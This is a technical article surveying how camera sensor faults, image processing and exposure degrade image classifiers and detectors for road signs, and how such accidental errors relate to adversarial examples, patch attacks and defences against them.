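| Colour fringes left uncorrected, milder of two levels | Image signal processor | 23 | 53 |
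| No working colour filter | Filter over the sensor | below 10 | below 10 |

Ordinary dirt had little effect on either score, but one pattern of raindrops more than halved both. With strong blur, no detector scored above 60, even though a person could still make out the vehicles. The ranking depends on the patterns the researchers chose, and they did not estimate how often a real lens looks like their worst case. Road signs are much smaller than cars, so the same drops could hide a sign completely.

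### Photon noise, saturation and dead pixels

Even a perfect lens leaves some randomness in the picture, because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel collects *N* photoelectrons on average (electrons that photons have freed in the photodiode), the number varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √*N*. Reading out the charge adds another random error, the read noise *r*, which does not depend on the light. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

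$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}$$

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a dim pixel that collects 100 photoelectrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100/√125, or about 9, so its value typically varies by about 11%. A bright pixel with 10,000 photoelectrons has a ratio of about 100 and varies by about 1%. Read noise makes almost no difference to the bright pixel, but at 10 photoelectrons it nearly halves the ratio, from 3.2 to 1.7. A higher gain brightens a dark image, but it multiplies the signal and the photon noise equally.

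A camera cannot always solve this by collecting more light, because bright parts of the scene saturate. Suppose each pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the sky behind a stop sign is 500 times brighter than the sign's shaded face. An exposure that just avoids saturating the sky leaves the sign with 20 photoelectrons per pixel and a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. A longer exposure would raise that ratio, but it would saturate the sky, and stray light from the sky could spill over the sign as flare.

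Dead pixels matter much less. Ceccarelli and Secci blackened up to 500 randomly chosen pixels in an image, and the worst result was that one detector's score fell from 88 to 84. They point out that an attacker can make a classifier fail by changing a few well-chosen pixels. Random faults are unlikely to land where the model is most sensitive.

Many sensors read their rows one after another, a design known as a rolling shutter. If the scene moves during the readout, vertical edges lean or bend. This distorts a distant stop sign only slightly and is a smaller problem than pulsing lights. A sensor that takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows reads the 19 rows that contain the sign in about 0.4 milliseconds.

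### LED signs that go dark

A painted stop sign reflects steady daylight, but traffic lights, variable speed limit signs and some flashing stop signs use LEDs. Their electronics often control brightness by switching the LEDs on and off very quickly. Deegan's *LED flicker* describes the result as a light that looks constant to a person but seems to flicker in camera images.

Suppose that a sign pulses 90 times a second, close to the lowest rate at which people do not notice the flicker, and that it is on for 10% of each cycle. A cycle lasts 11.1 milliseconds, of which the light is on for 1.1. A camera with an exposure of 1 millisecond records some of the light only if the exposure starts while the light is on or less than 1 millisecond before it comes on. This leaves a window of 2.1 milliseconds in every 11.1, so the camera misses the light altogether in about 81% of images:

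$$P(\text{dark}) = 1 - D - ft = 1 - 0.10 - 90 \times 0.001 = 0.81$$

*D* is the fraction of each cycle that the light is on, *f* is the number of pulses per second, and *t* is the exposure time in seconds. If the result is negative, the true probability is zero. In another 18% of images, the exposure captures only part of the pulse, so the sign looks too dim.

The 81% is an average over all possible timings, and successive images are far from independent. A camera that takes exactly 30 images a second takes one for every three pulses, so each exposure falls at the same point in the cycle and the sign is dark either in every image or in none. If the sign pulsed 90.1 times a second instead, the timing would drift through a full cycle every 10 seconds, and the sign would be dark for about 8 of them. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 90 metres in that time, and a tracker that bridges a few missing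 images could not make up for such a long gap.

One of the measures of flicker used by Imatest (2020), which makes camera-testing software, is the share of time in which the camera does not register the light at all. Imatest also measures the dark bands that appear when a rolling shutter records different rows of a sign at different points in the flicker cycle. TIER IV, which develops self-driving software, notes in *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* that flicker can make it hard to tell which colour of a traffic light is on. Radar and lidar cannot help with that because they do not detect colour.

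In this example, an exposure of at least 10 milliseconds would always catch some of the light. But an exposure that long may saturate the rest of the image on a sunny day, and it blurs anything that moves. Lamps that run on mains electricity are easier to record than LED signs because they vary at a known rate, so a camera can match its exposure to them, while LED signs have no common rate.

### What the image signal processor adds

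A photodiode does not distinguish colours, so most sensors have a mosaic of colour filters over their pixels. In each block of four pixels, two record green, one red and one blue. The processor estimates each pixel's two missing colour values from neighbouring pixels. These estimates are least reliable at sharp edges, such as those between the white letters and the red face of a stop sign.

The processor also adjusts the white balance by estimating the colour of the light and rescaling the image's colours to compensate. If the estimate is wrong, the red of the sign may shift towards orange or brown. The processor may also correct for the lens, which bends different colours by different amounts and leaves coloured fringes at the edges of objects. In the table above, leaving out this correction did far more harm than dirt on the lens, possibly because none of the six detectors was trained on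 pictures with altered colours. Finally, the processor may compress the image, discarding detail that a person would hardly miss.

All these steps vary between cameras. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues tested how much that matters. They fixed five phones to a mount in front of a computer screen, in a room with blackout curtains. The phones photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, from five angles. The researchers then ran one classifier, with fixed parameters, on the photographs.

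The classifier's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. The researchers call this instability. Average accuracy can hide it, because a classifier that is right on 60% of the photographs from each of two phones could be right on only one phone's photograph for anywhere from 0% to 80% of the pictures.

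They then varied one step at a time. To test compression and conversion, they used raw files from the two phones that could produce them. They had no access to the phones' own processors, so they compared two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, instead.

| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone (five models) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Program that converted the raw file | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
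| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Phone's chip and operating system, same image files | not reported | 0.6% |

The small figure in the last row came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, and it disappeared when the researchers used another format. Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing explains most of the instability between phones. This is less certain because instability fell by only 11.5% on average when they converted the raw files from both phones with the same program. They suggest that the phones had already partly processed the "raw" files. Differences between the lenses and sensors could also explain some of the remaining instability.

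### Late images and a bent bracket

A correct image can still arrive late or not at all. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance at 25 miles per hour and 2.2 metres at 50. A single lost image matters less, because the next one usually follows within a thirtieth of a second.

To locate objects, the car also needs an accurate measurement of its camera's angle. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, the car's estimate of the position of an object 40 metres ahead shifts sideways by about 70 centimetres. The stop sign is as readable as before, but the car might place it beside the wrong road at a junction. The error remains until someone recalibrates the camera or the software corrects for it.

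### Why a small error can change the label

Two photographs can look the same to a person and still get different labels. Cidon and colleagues took two pictures of a water bottle a second or so apart, with a phone that nobody touched in between. The classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

A classifier gives every possible label a score and returns the label with the highest. Let *m* be the margin by which "stop sign" leads its closest rival in a clean image. Suppose that camera noise changes the margin by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the rival wins is then

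$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the margin is three times σ, the label changes in about one image in 740. If it equals σ, the label changes in 16% of images, and if it is a tenth of σ, in 46%. The same amount of noise can therefore be harmless to one image and decisive for another. Images with a small margin are close to the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible images where the label changes.

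The phone photographs mostly fit this pattern. When the classifier labeled one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly, it was usually unsure of both, and its scores for right and wrong answers had almost the same spread. In a noticeable minority of cases, though, it was very confident about one phone's photograph and unsure about the other's, so the difference between cameras must have changed the scores a lot.

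A detector has a second boundary, its confidence threshold. A sign detected with a confidence of 0.72 passes a threshold of 0.7, but a little noise may push it below. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) tested pedestrian detection at that threshold in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* and found that the detections that survived in poor images were mostly correct. This suggests that poor images cause more missed objects than false detections, at least when the threshold is high.

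Video gives another way to look for images near a boundary. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, together with up to ten frames on either side, a span of about 0.3 seconds each way. Four experts checked the neighbouring frames and removed those that looked different. The researchers then scored each model on the worst frame in every set:

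$$\text{acc}_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{b \in \mathcal{N}(a_i)} L(f(b), y_i)$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the chosen frame, 𝒩(*a*ᵢ) is the set of similar frames around it, *y*ᵢ is the correct label and *f*(*b*) is the model's label for frame *b*. *L* is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so a single mistake in the set counts as a failure.

Across 45 classifiers, median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and by 10 on the other. The most accurate model fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second. Three detectors lost 12 to 16 points, and they misplaced objects as well as mislabelling them. Training on images with added noise, blur or JPEG compression helped little, so compression is less likely to have been the main cause.

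These figures overstate the danger to a car. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each frame would make at least one error in 18% of sets of 20 frames, but a tracker could use the neighboring frames to correct nearly all of these errors. Things also moved slightly in front of the camera between frames, so not every change of label is a camera error. The experiment does show that a model can be highly accurate on single pictures without being consistent from one moment to the next.

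### The camera's choice of exposure

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used one camera and changed only its settings and the room lights. They displayed 2,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on a screen in a darkened room. They photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting). The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

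The table gives the accuracy of four models on the test half of the set. The manual settings were all 27 combinations of three shutter speeds, three apertures and three ISO values.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
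| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

For the two smaller models, automatic exposure was worse than the average manual setting, even though some manual settings made the picture almost useless. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 got 79.0% right on photographs from the five best settings and 4.5% from the five worst. Baek and colleagues argue that camera makers tune automatic exposure to please people, while a model does best on images that resemble its training pictures. Some of the model's best settings produced photographs so bright that a person would struggle to recognise the subject.

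Exposure mattered as much as the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. But the researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results, so a working camera would probably gain less. No single setting suits every scene, since switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18 points at the same manual setting.

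A screen also glows, whereas a road sign reflects light, so the camera's automatic exposure might handle a sign better, or at least differently. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting and has 192,000 test photographs. Printed pictures are closer to a roadside sign, though the camera and the picture still do not move.

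### From bad images to collisions

The effect on driving depends on how the car uses the images. Ceccarelli and Secci tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving program that relied on a single front camera and the car's speed. At each step, the program marked five points on the image as its intended path, and a simpler controller steered, accelerated and braked to follow them. The researchers altered every image before the program received it.

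The study tested 17 camera failures and a working camera in 150 simulated runs each, totaling 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of driving. The simulated town had 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, which started in the same positions each time. A run was unsuccessful if the car hit something or took too long.

With a working camera, the car had 4 collisions in 150 runs. It had 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with faint bands across the image, but these differences are too small to mean much. Strong blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and a completely black image had the worst effects. Some runs with a black image still succeeded because the destination was straight ahead and the car kept going. Most collisions happened at turns. The images were often good enough for the program to detect a vehicle directly in front, but too poor for it to plan a path round a corner.

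The driving program had trained on images with missing pixels, blur, noise and altered colours, so some of the failures resembled images it had trained on. The experiment made each failure permanent, which is realistic for a cracked lens but not for condensation that clears after a minute. It also measured collisions and delays instead of misread signs, so a car could pass a stop sign at an empty junction without stopping and still complete the run.

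### Corruption benchmarks

Photographing thousands of scenes with different cameras is slow, so most researchers degrade existing pictures in software. The standard test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Some kinds are much harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early neural network from 2012:

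$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

*E*ₛ,𝒸 is the model's error rate on corruption *c* at strength *s*. If a model's error rates at the five strengths are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, the corruption error is 200/400, or 50%. The overall score is the average corruption error over all 15 kinds of corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates stops the hardest corruptions from dominating that average, but it does not adjust for how common each one is, so snow and JPEG compression have equal weight whether the car drives in Norway or Arizona.

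A better score on ImageNet-C does not guarantee better results with a real camera. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that alter the training pictures heavily, on top of simpler colour changes. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on their own photographs fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real photographs taken at varied exposures, without any digital colour changes, raised accuracy on their photographs to 55.8%. The evidence against AugMix and DeepAugment isn't conclusive. Another ResNet-50 trained with both scored 11 points higher on ImageNet-ES than the plain version, though it had also trained on a much larger collection of pictures, which could explain the gain.

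Becker and colleagues criticise such tests more broadly. They argue that researchers mix up what caused a degradation, what it looks like and how strong it is. Their taxonomy therefore records both the cause of each degradation and its main visible effect, such as noise, blur or a change of colour. They measure its strength separately, by comparing the degraded picture with the original.

One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary 8-bit images is

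$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the two pictures. A lower ratio means more damage, and a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. When Becker and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to a standard set of photographs, "level 3" JPEG compression had a ratio of 26.7 decibels and "level 3" fog had a ratio of 12.3. The fog's squared error was about 28 times as large, although both corruptions have the same nominal strength.

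A higher level doesn't always change the pixels more, either. One corruption, which warps the picture like a sheet of rubber, measured 12.8 decibels at level 2 and 18.7 at level 3, where a higher figure means less change. The name of a corruption can also mislead, since two widely used programs both offer a "Gaussian blur" but assign different strengths to the same level.

Measuring how strongly an image has been damaged doesn't show how hard it is for a model. At level 1, fog changes pixel values far more than Gaussian noise does, but LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, rates the noise as the larger change. Becker and colleagues accept this limit and present their measures as descriptions of the damage, not predictions of a detector's errors.

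They also ran detectors on 5,000 photographs with 59 kinds of degradation, again at five severity levels each. The ImageNet-C corruptions generally impaired detection more than distortions from research on how people judge image quality, even at the same nominal level. Simulations of real camera and system faults behaved differently from both, and some caused sudden failures that the usual tests do not represent well.

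All of this requires a clean copy of each picture for comparison, and a photograph taken on a foggy road has no such copy. The main tests also apply only one degradation at a time, but on a wet evening, drops on the lens, low light and glare from oncoming headlights may all affect the same image from a car's camera.

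## Worst case and typical case: whether the two failures share a cause

A designer who wants to protect a car against both failures needs a model that stays accurate under the most harmful change an attacker can make. The model also has to stay accurate under most of the changes that sensor error causes in real cameras.

### The two goals as formulas

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and δ a change to its pixel values. *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model *f* gives a wrong answer. The designer wants to keep both of these quantities small:

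$$\text{worst case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

$$\text{typical case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q}\, L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Δ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and *Q* is the distribution of changes that cameras cause. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, states the second goal in terms of accuracy, with *Q* meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. The designer needs to know the limits on the attacker to use the first formula and the frequencies of the changes to use the second.

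A low average error guarantees little about the maximum error. Suppose there are a million equally likely patterns of dirt on a lens, and the model misreads the sign under only one of them. Its accuracy over the patterns is 99.9999%, but an attacker who can choose the pattern will choose that one. The average error can never exceed the maximum, so a model that withstands every change in Δ, the set of allowed changes, also withstands any accident within Δ. Many accidents fall outside Δ because it usually contains only small changes. Fog, for example, changes an image a great deal.

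*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes probabilistic robustness, a goal between these two that requires the model to be right with high probability over the allowed changes. It presents this as a compromise between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and worst-case training, which is robust but overly conservative. The model in the dirt example would easily meet this standard. That may be good enough for dirt, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can search for the pattern that still fools the model.

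### A linear classifier

The simplest model for which one can calculate the gap is a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the image's *d* pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. Let *m* be the margin, which here is the total for a clean picture of a stop sign, and let |*w*| be the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The most efficient attack changes each pixel value in proportion to its weight, in the direction that lowers the total. The nearest error is then at a distance of

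$$D = \frac{m}{|w|}$$

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Its effect on the total has a standard deviation of σ|*w*|, so

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma |w|}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

This reaches 1% when σ = *D*/2.33. But the noise has a component in each of the *d* pixel values, so its total length is about σ√*d*, and

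$$\frac{\text{length of noise}}{\text{distance to nearest error}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2.33}$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has *d* = 150,528 values, noise that causes an error once in a hundred tries is about 167 times as large as a computed change that causes an error every time.

Most of the noise cancels out because it raises the classifier's weighted sum at some pixel values and lowers it at others. Suppose all the weights have the same size, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels out of 255, and the classifier errs in 1% of cases. An attacker can make every change move the sum in the same direction, so changing about 9,000 of the 150,528 values by a single level each would be enough to flip the label.

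### Curved boundaries

A neural network's decision boundary isn't flat, so this ratio might not apply to it. After Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had separated robustness to random noise from robustness to attack for linear and quadratic classifiers, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the theory to any classifier whose boundaries curve only slightly. They also considered cases between the two extremes. In these, chance selects *k* directions in the space of images, and the attacker finds the most harmful change that uses only those directions. The smallest such change that causes an error has a length of about

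$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \times D$$

With *k* = *d*, the attacker has complete freedom and the length is *D*. With *k* = 1, the change is random apart from its size, and the length is on the order of √*d* times *D*. Because of the square root, an attacker who loses 99% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. The average measured length was within 10% of the prediction for every value of *k* they tried, down to *d*/100. In one demonstration, they allowed only changes built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which left about one direction in 228. The network labelled the altered picture "pineapple", although the picture looked the same as the original.

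The proof requires very flat boundaries. At every point on a boundary, a ball must fit on either side with a radius at least 5*d*/*k* times the distance to the nearest error, which is 5,000 times that distance when *k* = *d*/1000. The researchers estimated the curvature from two-dimensional slices through the boundary and found it low enough for this case. For a single random direction (*k* = 1), the radius would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance. The theory therefore covers ordinary random noise only by assuming a flatness that the researchers did not confirm.

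### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the same geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that the two research fields are studying essentially one problem. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model made errors 1% of the time, then used a standard gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. For most images in two collections, the distance they found was close to that prediction.

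The researchers therefore think adversarial examples are no closer to the original image than we should expect from a model that sometimes makes mistakes on noisy images. Estimates of that distance based on the error rate in noise can still be poor for a particular image. When noise was added to a photograph of a panda, a model labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 from the original photograph, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack found one at 0.189, and it found an error at 0.024 when the researchers accepted any wrong label.

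Their second argument does not assume a flat boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much space surrounds a set of a given probability. Take any image, make many copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let μ be the share of copies that the model gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error satisfies

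$$\varepsilon^{*} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the bound is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. No model can escape this limit, whatever its design or training. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far as possible from the other copies, and any other shape with the same error rate brings them closer.

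The distance grows only slowly as errors become rarer. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million roughly doubles the bound, from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculated that, with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the bound allowed a distance of 5, and a change of that size is still almost invisible in an ImageNet picture. The five models they tested were already close to the bound, so they could become much harder to attack on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

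The theorem applies to noisy copies, so the clean original could in principle be far from any error. This matters less for a camera than for a digital file, because every photograph already contains noise. But σ = 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, or 10% of the full range, while a well-lit pixel in the earlier example varied by only about 1%. Applying the bound to a car's camera in daylight would require the model's error rate at that much lower noise level.

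The wider claim that the two kinds of robustness improve together also has at least one exception. A model for handwritten digits that was trained to withstand small computed changes did withstand them, but it performed worse than an ordinary model in random noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. In their experiments with photographs, training against attacks reduced errors under noise but increased them in fog.

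### Predictive but fragile features

The geometric argument does not explain why models learn boundaries so close to ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the reason in the training pictures. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two possible labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

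$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most harmful allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features are predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model will use these features as readily as it uses the shape of an ear or a tail.

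These definitions help explain how a model can cope with noise but fail under attack. If a linear feature's average agreement with the label is 0.2 and an attacker can shift it by 0.5, the attack can lower the agreement to −0.3, so that the feature points to the wrong label. Random noise with a mean of zero makes the feature's value less precise but leaves the average agreement at 0.2. A model that combines many such features can average out much of the noise, but an attacker can shift them all in the same direction.

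To test whether fragile features are predictive, the researchers altered training pictures slightly so that an ordinary model gave each one a chosen wrong label, then made that label the official one. A picture that still looked like a dog to any person might now be labelled "cat". A new model trained on these pictures achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Nothing that a person could see in the training pictures could have trained the model to recognise real cats, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

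In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a model trained to withstand attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a model that withstood attacks fairly well. Together, the experiments are good evidence that much of the weakness comes from the data, but they don't show that all of it does. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features at all.

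The theory also predicts that attacks carry over between models, since models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same fragile features. In the rooftop test of commercial cars, the patterns carried over in only 2 of 30 combinations. This is weak evidence against the theory, because printing, distance and the cars' other software could also have made the patterns fail, and Ilyas and colleagues used small digital changes in their experiments.

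Later papers disagree about what these features are. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published replies in the journal *Distill*, and even the initially sceptical groups mostly replicated and extended the results. The paper also asks whether the features belong to the world or are artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the original definition of usefulness is too narrow, and proposes counting a feature as truly useful only if it helps models trained in quite different ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes an alternative explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

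### Noise from a real camera

Gaussian noise is a convenient but inaccurate model of sensor error. Photon noise grows with brightness, filling in missing colours spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours, and flare and raindrops change whole regions of the image.

For a linear classifier, it is easy to see why this matters. If the errors in different pixel values are related, a covariance matrix Σ describes how they vary together, and the error probability becomes

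$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

A sensor error that is correlated between pixels could be harmless or almost as damaging as an attack, depending on how closely its pattern matches the pattern of the weights. Suppose the weights are equal in size and an exposure error brightens every pixel value by one level. If half of the weights are positive and half are negative, the effects cancel and the total stays the same. If they all have the same sign, the error moves the total as much as an attacker could by changing every value by one level. The factor of 167 therefore applies only to noise that is independent between pixels.

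*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to correlated Gaussian noise, rounding errors and noise that affects only a few pixels, which brings the theory closer to a real sensor. The extended theory is also consistent with the small effect of randomly blackened pixels in Ceccarelli and Secci's tests. But the isoperimetric bound does not cover flare, which is neither small nor random in this sense.

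Ford and colleagues found by accident how much the kind of noise can matter. Their network, trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, labelled 57% of pictures correctly at the strongest noise level in ImageNet-C. It labelled only 10% correctly on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files, although a person would struggle to see the difference. A low error rate in Gaussian noise therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on the images that a car's processor delivers.

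### Large changes to few pixels

Patches differ from the attacks in these theories because the attacker may change some pixels as much as a printer allows and cannot change the rest at all. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the patched image as

$$x \oplus p = (1-\mu)\odot x + \mu \odot p$$

Here *p* is the patch, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and μ is now a mask, not an error rate, equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The allowed set contains every image produced by varying *p*, with no limit on the patch's colours. A patch attack that uses expectation over transformation combines the two original goals by taking a maximum over patterns and an average over views.

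The linear classifier still gives a rough estimate of a patch's effect. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image and contains 768 colour values. In the earlier example, where noise of 10 levels caused 1% errors, a computed patch could flip the label by shifting each of these values by only about 12 levels. A patch that shifted each value by 100 levels up or down at random would flip it about once in 1,800 tries. Computing the pattern instead of choosing it at random increases the patch's effect by a factor of about √768, or 28, which is large but much less than the factor of 388 available to someone who can alter the whole image.

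Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested this kind of scaling on real networks in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They let an attack change only a random subset of the pixel values, each by at most ε. The attack's success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the share of values it could change, as a linear model predicts, and dropped sharply only when that share was below about 10%. By this rule, changing 0.5% of the values by 196 levels is equivalent to changing all of them by one. However, their subsets were scattered across the image, while a sticker is a single block that can also hide part of the object.

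A blank or random sticker hides as much of a picture as a computed one of the same size, so it is the right comparison. Pintor and colleagues computed ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and tested 127 networks with these and with random patches. With random patches, each network's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy on clean pictures. With computed patches, the networks' accuracies departed further from that line. A network's accuracy on clean pictures is therefore a good guide to its accuracy when an accidental blot of this size covers part of the picture, but a less reliable guide to its accuracy under attack.

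The patch was also much more effective against a network the researchers had used to compute it. ResNet-18, which they had used, fell from 69.7% accuracy to 28.9% and gave the attacker's chosen label for 43.1% of the pictures. GoogLeNet, which they had not used, fell from 69.7% to 46.9% and gave the chosen label for 9.0%. Some of GoogLeNet's loss may come from the patch covering the object.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared accident and attack more directly. They trained two networks in the same way. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. DeiT-small is a vision transformer, which divides the image into 196 squares and weights them using a mechanism called attention. The researchers either degraded some of the squares with the ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength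 or replaced squares with adversarial patches. The table shows how often each network then mislabelled pictures that both had labelled correctly before the changes.

| Change to the image | Share of image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted squares | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| All 196 squares corrupted | 100% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| One computed patch | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Four computed patches | 2% | 87.2% | 100% |

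One small patch did far more harm than corruption over 32 times the area. The comparison somewhat favours the attack, because a patch completely replaces the part of the picture it covers, while a corrupted square still shows some of the original.

The ranking of the networks is stronger evidence against a shared cause. DeiT-small did better than ResNet-50 with corruption but much worse with patches, and a smaller pair of networks showed the same reversal. If one general weakness caused both kinds of error, the same network should have done better with both. Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention, which gives little weight to a corrupted square but can give a great deal to a computed patch. The pixel to which DeiT-small's output was most sensitive lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50. Brown and colleagues' idea that a patch works by being more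 prominent than any real object therefore fits the transformer better than the convolutional network.

This reversal may not hold for a sticker on a road sign. The researchers aligned each patch exactly with one of the transformer's squares, and *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that shifting the patch by a single pixel sharply reduced the success rate in those experiments. A sticker on a stop sign moves across the grid of squares as the car approaches, so an attacker would need a pattern that works at any alignment.

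## Defences against a deliberate patch

A manufacturer can't count on keeping a patch defence secret, because an attacker can buy the car and study it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) therefore assumes an attacker who has the code and data of both the detector and the defence and understands how the manufacturer has deployed them. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

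Adapting to a defence often takes only a small change to the attacker's calculation. Many defences are a step *D* that cleans up the image before the model receives it. The attacker can put that step into the formula for computing a patch:

$$\max_{p} \ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,l}\left[\log P(y_t \mid D(A(p, t, x, l)))\right]$$

As before, *A* pastes the patch into a background image. The search now favours patterns that still work after the clean-up.

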